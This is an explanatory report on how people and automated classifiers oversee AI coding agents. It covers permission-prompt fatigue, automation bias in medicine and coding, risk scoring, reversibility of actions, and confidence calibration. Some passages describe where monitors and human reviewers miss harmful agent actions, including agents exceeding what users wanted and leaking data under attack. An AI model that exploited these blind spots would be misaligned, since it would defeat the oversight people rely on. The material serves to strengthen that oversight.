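False feedback can push the criterion the other way. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training search 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. That group then missed fewer cancers than the group without feedback, but it raised more false alarms, and its sensitivity was no better.

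The meta-analysis included no comparisons with a prevalence below 1%, though many approval queues probably fall in that range. The best-known evidence for it comes from a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs found that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so expectation may not fully explain the misses.

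Researchers have long disputed whether these misses are mostly motor errors. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get used to answering "no" and press the key too quickly to stop themselves. Letting them correct their previous answer removed the low-prevalence effect. That result would be useful for approval software, because an undo button is easy to add. However, Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, point out that other researchers failed to replicate it and that Mitroff later co-wrote a paper that reported the low-prevalence effect.

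Peltier and Becker also tested whether people who stay vigilant are better at finding rare targets. Among 141 students, the correlation between the two was only 0.29, while accuracy on common targets and accuracy on rare ones correlated at 0.67. This supports treating vigilance and prevalence as separate problems. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the vigilance score was the difference between two parts of a 15-minute task, and such scores are noisy, which lowers any correlation.

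Some of the decline in detections during a watch may occur because people start out expecting too many targets and gradually learn how rare they are. In 1978, Craig found support for this in 30 published vigilance studies.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that resembles a real approval gate much more closely than studies of mammograms or baggage images do. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it was harmless. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with its automated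 classifier's decisions on the same commands.

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures for the disagreements make it possible to work out the full table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting the human veto commands as well as the classifier would therefore have stopped only 6 more commands, and 110 would have passed both. With this many testers, chance probably moved the human figure by no more than about two percentage points.

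Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Declining vigilance, habituation and learning that prompts are harmless would all produce such a drop. The experiment can't separate them because time, repetition and experience of harmless prompts increased together. Another possible explanation is that careless testers were more common among those who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get through more. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

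The low rate at the start is more surprising than the decline. About 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failures. Testers may have formed a habit of approving in earlier work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened in a temporary environment.

That last possibility is a serious problem for the experiment. Nothing in the environment belonged to the testers, so approving a destructive command could be a sensible way to get on with the task. Stakes seem to affect performance. In another of their experiments, Kunar and colleagues found that people missed fewer cancers in mammograms after reading about the medical importance of the search. They also cite research suggesting that the usual vigilance decline may not occur among professionals reading real mammograms. Programmers working on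 their own projects might therefore catch considerably more than 13.6%.

Other features of the experiment probably made the testers look better than ordinary users. They knew somebody was evaluating them, and every session contained a dangerous prompt, presumably far more often than most programmers encounter one. It is hard to say which set of features had the larger effect. But the human rate would have to rise more than sixfold to match the classifier's, so the ranking seems much more reliable than the size of the gap.

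Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the result is an average across people and doesn't describe any individual. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every prompt and would catch nearly everything, or perhaps everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An organisation could improve detection a great deal by choosing its reviewers well only if the first explanation is right. Testing the same people repeatedly would show which one is.

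Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the testers failed to recognise the danger (low sensitivity) or noticed something odd and let it pass (a lenient criterion). The catch rate alone is also an incomplete score, since a reviewer who rejected every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

Finally, the company was testing its own product and used the result to justify making the classifier the default. Clearly dangerous commands may also be easier to catch for a classifier whose instructions list many kinds of dangerous action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted in August that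 people stop reading confirmations, but noted that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks through malicious text. Independent researchers could repeat the human half of the experiment fairly easily, preferably on projects that the testers care about.

### Approval rates and standing permissions

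Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in ordinary use according to the March article, and 97% according to the August one. The increase might be due to people reading less, better agents, different users or a different way of counting.

Careful and careless reviewers have similar approval rates when few prompts are harmful, so neither figure measures carelessness. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and users reject 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they prefer a different approach. If they approve every harmful prompt, the approval rate is 97.0%. If they reject every one, it is 96.9%. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

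Users' efforts to avoid prompts are stronger evidence that they find them a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, though it is not entirely clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The two permissions are nearly equivalent, since a Python program can also delete files or send them to a stranger.

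At some point, 62% of users had also switched off permission checks for a session or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. According to the March article, many people write the broad rules for convenience. The classifier's mode suspends these rules because they would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the check.

A standing rule can improve or damage the reviewer's attention, depending on what it covers. Suppose rules approve 800 of the 1,000 daily proposals in the earlier example. If they match only harmless commands, such as running the tests, the reviewer gets the other 200 proposals, including all 10 harmful ones. The share of harmful proposals rises from 1% to 5%, and the reviewer sees fewer identical prompts to get used to. If the rules are so broad that they cover harmful and harmless commands alike, about 8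 of the harmful ones run without any prompt, and the share of harmful proposals among the 200 left to review stays at about 1%.

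## When reviewers accept wrong recommendations

A rested reviewer who reads every prompt can still approve a harmful proposal, because an agent that asks to run a command is in effect recommending it. If an automated checker raises no flag, that is in effect a second recommendation. Both are usually right, so following them is usually sensible. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such advice instead of checking for oneself, and it leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following wrong advice, such as approving a delete command that names the wrong folder. An *omission error* is overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it, such as reading only the flagged files in a code change when the fault is in another file.

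Researchers used to study automation bias separately from *complacency*, which means monitoring an automated process too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained both by how people divide their attention. For example, a pilot may steer by hand while an automatic system monitors the engines. If that system has worked for hours, checking the engine gauges seems to waste time that could go to steering, so the pilot checks them less often and may notice a failure too late. Advice has a similar effect because it gives people an answer before they have gathered the evidence. They may then gather less of it, or look at contradictory evidence without taking it in.

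Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If they are right, a supervisor with six coding agents will tend to do the least checking on the agent that has caused the least trouble. This is a reasonable use of limited attention, but it makes a serious mistake by that agent easier to miss.

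### Experiments with planted errors

To measure commission errors, researchers usually mix wrong advice with right advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a well-known example by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

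| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, as if they could hardly tell them apart. They may have rejected more of the wrong suggestions but replaced some with another wrong rating. Someone who accepted all 40 suggestions would have been right on 28, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced group would score about 62% on those 40 and the very experienced group about 71%, so only the very experienced group would do better than accepting every suggestion, by about one percentage point.

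The experiment had no condition without advice, so it can't show how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy. The 12 mammograms may also have been harder than the rest.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI predictions. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician judged two cases alone, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Accuracy was 73% without predictions, 2.9 percentage points higher with the standard model and 11.3 points lower with the biased one.

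Wrong advice therefore did about four times as much harm as ordinary advice did good. If a share $q$ of all advice came from the biased model, advice would still help on average as long as

$$2.9\,(1-q) > 11.3\,q$$

which holds when $q$ is below about 20%. This treats all diagnostic errors as equally serious, which they aren't, but it shows why a system can improve average accuracy and still cause many of the remaining mistakes.

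Training in how AI works does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians with such training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Those given only sound recommendations scored 85% on average, while those given deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. The gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of the help that good advice would have given.

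The measured rate at which people follow wrong advice depends heavily on what researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI predictions. The study counted only cases in which wrong advice overturned an earlier correct judgment, and found a rate of 7%. Earlier medical studies that used the same measure found 6% to 11%. This measure leaves out people who were wrong on their own, including those whose mistake the advice confirmed.

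Figures from ordinary practice are higher, though the cause of the errors is harder to identify. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. At 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of them entered the final medical notes. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes these results together with a later trial of 9,691 patients, which found no significant difference in treatment failure. A harmful recommendation in the notes doesn't always harm the patient, and the same system reduced existing risks in 118 visits.

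### Silent defects in an agent's code

Medical advice is usually a single answer, whereas a coding agent returns work that may be mostly right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check such work. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python knowledge to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the supplied checks fail in two others, and contained a *silent defect*, an error that the checks did not catch, in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

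In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. Most of the others did not slip through because people had failed to check at all:

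| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checking a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Producing evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognising the defect | 30 |
| Fixing it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a test that targeted them. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five further tasks, a participant's own test output showed the defect, but they didn't recognise it.

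These misses seem to have happened because participants treated the passed checks as evidence about requirements that the checks did not cover, which is an omission error. Rarity can't explain them, since four of the six tasks contained some kind of defect. The misses in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers had a different cause, since one look at the command should have been enough there.

Participants also rarely realized they had missed something, and rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 failures. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence ratings, at least when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. Successful participants spent 10.8 minutes on a task and unsuccessful ones 5.8, but part of that difference is time spent fixing the defects they found.

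A visible failure may make people check more carefully for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since the second figure comes from only six people. Participants also caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If their extra caution had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling to 9%. Some of the drop from 50% to 9% is therefore probably due to chance or differences between the people.

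Seeing the results of their own work may have had a larger effect on participants. Halfway through, they learned how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often than before, but their tests were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the results made them suspect a trap. The share of people who fixed the defect also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate describes these defects better than it describes coding agents in general.

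### What makes wrong advice harder to reject

There is good evidence that people accept more errors when the errors are hard to check. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people were asked to verify greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of errors where a digit was wrong, about 77% where the number came from the wrong row or column, and 31% where spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules. These errors differed in more than difficulty, but the range of results in the coding study supports the same conclusion.

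Beck and colleagues also tested how the effort of correcting an error affects reviewers. They randomly assigned half of the participants to only mark wrong figures as incorrect, and the other half to also enter the right ones. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but it also "corrected" fewer figures that were already right. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though that difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to object without making them less accurate overall, much like the stricter criterion people adopt when targets are rare.

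Approval prompts often make it easier to accept a proposal than to reject it. Accepting takes one key press, while a useful rejection requires the reviewer to explain what the agent should do instead. If accepting a wrong proposal does far more harm than rejecting a correct one, it would be better to make both answers equally easy and ask for the explanation afterwards.

Knowledge of the subject helps reviewers catch wrong recommendations, but they still miss some. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave the wrong rating for more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some with false AI findings of an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false findings unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with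 it, while the share among very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. With so few readers, one cautious person could change a group's result a lot. But knowledge also helped in the coding study, where beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

Experience with AI tools seems much less useful. In the coding study, people who often delegated work to agents caught no more defects than those who rarely did, and the trained physicians described above still followed bad advice. An organisation choosing someone to approve database changes should therefore probably pick a person who knows databases over one who knows the agent.

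If people direct their attention to whatever seems to need it, they should also check a system less once it has proved reliable. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking an AI system's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing well. But in an experiment by Beck and colleagues, making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong had no clear effect on how people judged the next seven. Three suggestions are very few compared with hundreds of approvals, so we can infer little from this experiment about trust that builds up over months.

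Participants who already liked AI and automation accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics were more accurate even though they also changed more figures that were right. Fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude questions. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways.

Competing tasks are central to Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency, but automation bias can occur without them. In most of the experiments above, people had one task at a time and still followed bad advice. Somebody who answers prompts between meetings may well do worse, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

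The evidence on time pressure is contradictory. Rosbach and colleagues limited the time experts had for half of the images. Under the limit, the experts did not abandon correct judgments more often, but they relied more on the AI and ended up further from the truth when they followed a wrong prediction. The researchers cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Deadlines sometimes make people ignore advice, perhaps because consulting it takes time.

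### Rejecting good advice

A reviewer can also trust a system too little. When the advice is a number, researchers measure its influence by the *weight of advice*. If $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 46% has moved 6 of the 20 points towards the prediction, giving it a weight of 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues report that this is about the average weight people give advice across many studies. If the adviser is as accurate as the person and their errors are independent, a weight of 0.5, which averages the two estimates, would usually be better. People therefore tend to undervalue advice, although the experts in the tumour study gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. A high weight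 alone doesn't show bias, because the right weight depends on who is more accurate.

Reviewers can lose a lot of accuracy by relying too little on a good system. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six difficult written cases. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources scored 76%, and the others scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that outperformed them. Some may have dismissed its correct answers, but others may have asked it poor questions and never seen a good answer. The score also rewarded complete written reasoning, which a language model produces easily.

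Automated advice improves results in some real settings. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. A reviewer who rejected the system's suggestions on principle would lose such gains.

Warning reviewers to be more suspicious may therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong recommendations but reject more right ones, much as the false feedback from Kunar and colleagues led people to miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. A better remedy would improve reviewers' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

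### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation might improve sensitivity by letting the reviewer check the system's reasons. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing about half of their clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced each prediction. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw explanations and by 11.3 among those who did not. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This is discouraging because the explanations revealed the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

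Written explanations did no better in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. Physicians gave a diagnosis, could revise it after seeing a language model's answer, and could revise it again after seeing the model's reasoning. When the answer was misleading, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect.

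Explanations also add little when the advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the relevant parts of the image raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

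An explanation probably helps only if it is easier to check than the recommendation. For example, a coding agent that asks to delete a folder could explain that the folder contains temporary files. That sounds equally plausible whether or not it is true, and the reviewer has to open the folder to check. The explanation could instead list the files that the command would delete, which takes a few seconds to read and gives the reviewer new evidence that may directly show any mistake.

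Showing the model's uncertainty could help reviewers decide where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) introduces a display for physicians that shows the model's usual accuracy and a coloured confidence signal for each case.

The value of a display like this depends on how well confidence separates right advice from wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the display marks 20 as uncertain. If 8 of the wrong ones are among those 20, a reviewer who examines only the marked cases can catch 8 errors with a fifth of the work. If the system is equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong, the marked cases will contain only 2 errors on average. The other 8 will appear in a reassuring colour, which might make the reviewer less likely to question them than they would be without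 the display.

Even informative confidence scores may not improve decisions. In a 2020 experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people followed an AI system more readily when it displayed high confidence, as they should, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The people and the system tended to find the same cases difficult, so low confidence scores prompted people to rely on their own judgment in cases where it was also weak.

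### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to protect independent judgment is to withhold the advice until the person has given an answer. This is one of several *cognitive forcing* designs, which make people think before accepting a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Participants either decided first and could then revise, had to wait for the suggestion, or saw it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced agreement with wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance, which is a problem for software whose users can switch them off.

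Deciding first does not fully protect reviewers from wrong recommendations. The physicians in the study of blood diseases had already committed to a diagnosis, and misleading answers still did harm. The pathologists had also judged every image before they saw the AI's predictions, and they then abandoned some of their correct judgments, although after two weeks they may not have remembered their original judgments.

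The method also records what the advice changed. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors judged 20 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, then saw the AI's marking of the same image and said whether they would order a further scan. Once the true diagnosis is known, an organisation can use such records to count how often advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one, which it can't do with only a log of final approvals.

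A reviewer can't judge a command before seeing it, so approval software would have to adapt the idea. It could hide the automated checker's verdict until the reviewer has entered their own. For larger pieces of work, it could ask the reviewer to write down one thing that must be true of the result before opening it. A reviewer who wrote "a charge and an equal refund leave a balance of zero" would already have a test that exposes the billing defect. The most common failure in the coding study was running checks that weren't aimed at any particular risk. Writing down a requirement first addresses that failure, but the study didn't test this approach.

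The extra step also takes time. If it adds 2 minutes to a 4-minute review, the 336 minutes available each day at 70% utilisation are enough for 56 reviews instead of 84. With 1,000 proposals a day, an organisation could use the extra step only for the few with the most serious potential consequences, and would need a way to identify them before a person has read them.

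## Scoring proposals by confidence and risk

An organisation that cannot examine every proposal closely can give each one a score and send those with the worst scores to a person. Software may label this score "confidence" or "risk", but the score can combine the probability that the proposal is wrong, the damage if it is wrong, and whether anyone can undo that damage.

Suppose an agent wants to reword a paragraph in an internal guide and to delete a database table that seems unused. There is a 30% chance that the new wording is worse, which would cost somebody 10 minutes. There is only a 1% chance that something still depends on the table, but rebuilding it would take 100 hours. Ranking by the probability of error puts the paragraph first. Multiplying each probability by the damage reverses the order:

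| Proposal | Chance of error | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the paragraph | 30% | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Delete the table | 1% | 6,000 minutes | 60 minutes |

A backup changes the result again. Let $p$ be the probability of error, $D$ the damage if nobody undoes it, $c$ the cost of undoing it and $u$ the probability that somebody notices in time. Then

$$\text{expected loss} = p\,[\,u\,c + (1-u)\,D\,]$$

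If restoring the table takes 30 minutes and somebody always notices a mistaken deletion while the backup exists, the deletion's expected loss falls to 0.3 minutes and the paragraph ranks first. If people notice only 90% of mistaken deletions in time, the expected loss is about 6 minutes and the deletion ranks first again.

A single scale often hides these differences. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) grades the risk of an agent's actions from 3 (none) to 0, and gives a 1 to both "likely" mild harm and "possible" severe harm. A reviewer who sees only the 1 can't tell which of the two it means. The 1-to-10 scale that Anthropic applied to nearly a million agent actions rates only how bad the consequences could be if something went wrong, not how likely that is.

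### Whether an action can be undone

Whether an action can be reversed often depends more on the setting than on the command. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a team can reset a test database but can't unsend a message.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read to R4 for effects such as a message delivered to outsiders. An action belongs in R1, exact restoration, only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, undoing can do harm. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased edits that a second writer had made after the agent's.

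Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call and put 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, but that figure counts actions rather than tools, and an agent may read a thousand files for every email it sends. The tool ratings are uncertain. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI assistant and settled on a class for 148, of which only 75 matched the original. The review reduced the number of sampled tools in R1 from 31 to 2, so claims that an action is fully reversible (R1) seem to need the most checking.

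A class can also be too coarse, because two reversible actions may differ greatly in how hard they are to reverse. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calculates the worst-case recovery cost and suggests that an agent escalate if no acceptable budget covers it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) adds that a better model can't make an action easier to reverse once it has happened. Better tools can make reversal easier, for example by holding each email for ten minutes before sending it.

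### Five ways to produce a score

Reversibility and damage depend largely on the action and its setting, so people can often assess them in advance. The probability that a particular proposal is wrong or harmful is harder to know. There are five common ways to estimate it:

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A list of actions and their risks | Almost none | Misses unlisted or disguised actions |
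| Stated confidence | The model's text output | A line of text | Overconfidence |
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's probabilities | Almost none | Confuses wording with meaning |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Several answers to one request | A full run per answer | Repeats the same mistake |
| A separate judge | A second model call with enough context | One call or a whole investigation | Accepts plausible but wrong work |

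**Fixed rules** are predictable and need few resources, but they are only as good as their assumptions. A rule might treat every database command that begins with `SELECT` as harmless because such commands normally only read data. Waghmare and Sufi warn that this check isn't enough, since a `SELECT` command can call functions that do more than read data.

Rules can also take earlier steps into account. In Waghmare and Sufi's system, once an agent has read data, any later action that could send data out counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of agents under attack. It flagged all 29 harmful actions they could identify, while a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing flagged 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, it raised approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. All 11 extra catches came from treating visits to web pages as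 a possible way to leak data, so the result is little evidence of how well the rule catches other kinds of attack.

**Stated confidence** is the easiest score to obtain, because the developer only has to ask the model for a percentage. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with experiments, reports that models tend to give high, round numbers and that training them on human preferences may make this worse.

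**Token probabilities** come from the way a language model works, which is to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. *Trust No Tool* (2026) compares the probabilities of two labels for a proposed action:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{P(\text{high risk})}{P(\text{low risk}) + P(\text{high risk})}$$

If the model gives "high risk" a probability of 0.6 and "low risk" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This is straightforward with fixed labels, but in free text the probability of one answer is split between wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so a model can look unsure when only the wording varies. Probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

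**Agreement** avoids that restriction. If a model answers the same request ten times and proposes the same command seven times, the score is 70%. A model that makes the same mistake every time therefore gets a perfect score. The developer also has to pay for ten answers and decide which ones count as the same. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, while the same command may have different effects if its environment has changed.

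**A separate judge** can look at the proposal in context. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses fixed rules for clear cases and has a language model score the rest from 0 to 100. On 125 actions that Turan chose mostly because they were hard to judge, no cut-off caught every dangerous action without also flagging nearly every safe one.

Other judges also raise many false alarms. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares several guards on simulated attacks. Its own method missed 4% of risky cases and wrongly flagged 37% of harmless ones, while a guard called Sentinel missed 5% and wrongly flagged 90%. At a 37% false-alarm rate, the organisation with 1,000 proposals a day would get over 360 false alarms, more than four times the 84 proposals one person can review carefully. Harmless proposals in ordinary work may be easier to recognise than those in an attack test, so the real figure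 could be much lower.

### Calibration in a small example

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If an agent is 80% confident in each of 100 proposals and 80 turn out to be right, it is calibrated at that level. To measure calibration across all levels, researchers group proposals with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with the share that were right. In this invented example, an agent has made 100 proposals:

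| Average confidence | Proposals | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 points |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of proposals in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

The agent's stated confidence differs from its actual success rate by an average of 11 percentage points. This figure depends somewhat on how the researcher draws the bins, and it doesn't show whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. Here the agent is overconfident in every bin.

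Somebody who knows these results could reduce the ECE on these proposals to zero by replacing 95% with 80%, 75% with 65% and 55% with 50%. But the ECE would also be zero if every proposal got a score of 68%, the overall share that were right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated even though right and wrong answers get the same number.

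### Why a threshold needs good ranking

The constant score lacks *ranking ability*, the tendency to give right proposals higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right proposal scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The agent in the example has an AUROC of 0.64, and correcting its scores bin by bin leaves this unchanged.

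The usefulness of a threshold, the score at which proposals start going to a person, depends mainly on how well the score ranks proposals. If a reviewer has time for 20 of the 100 proposals, the best choice is the 20 in the lowest bin, which include 10 of the 32 wrong ones. A random 20 would include about 6. The same 20 go to the reviewer whether that bin is labelled 55% or the more accurate 50%. With enough past results, an organisation can choose a useful threshold even if the score is badly calibrated.

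Confidence scores must be calibrated when their values are used in a calculation. In the highest bin, the agent implies a 5% chance of error, but the actual rate is 20%. Multiplying the implied chance by the damage would make every expected loss in that bin four times too small, and a dangerous proposal could rank below a trivial one from a better-calibrated agent. A policy such as "review anything with more than a 5% chance of error" also requires calibration, because it would let the proposals in this bin skip review.

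Well-calibrated confidence in each step also doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence in the whole task. Lin and colleagues give the example of a two-step task in which both steps depend on the same coin toss. The task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, but never if one needs heads and the other needs tails. In both cases, 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated for each step, but multiplying the two gives 25%, which is wrong for the task. An organisation that wants to score whole tasks should therefore check its scores against the outcomes of whole tasks.

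### How well models and agents know when they are wrong

Some models judge fairly well whether their short answers are right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers the models could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a certain day. The benchmark uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

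Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but those two models' scores were equal to three decimal places, and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. The models that did worse than honest guessing despite reasonable accuracy are better evidence that a model can be reasonably accurate but poorly calibrated.

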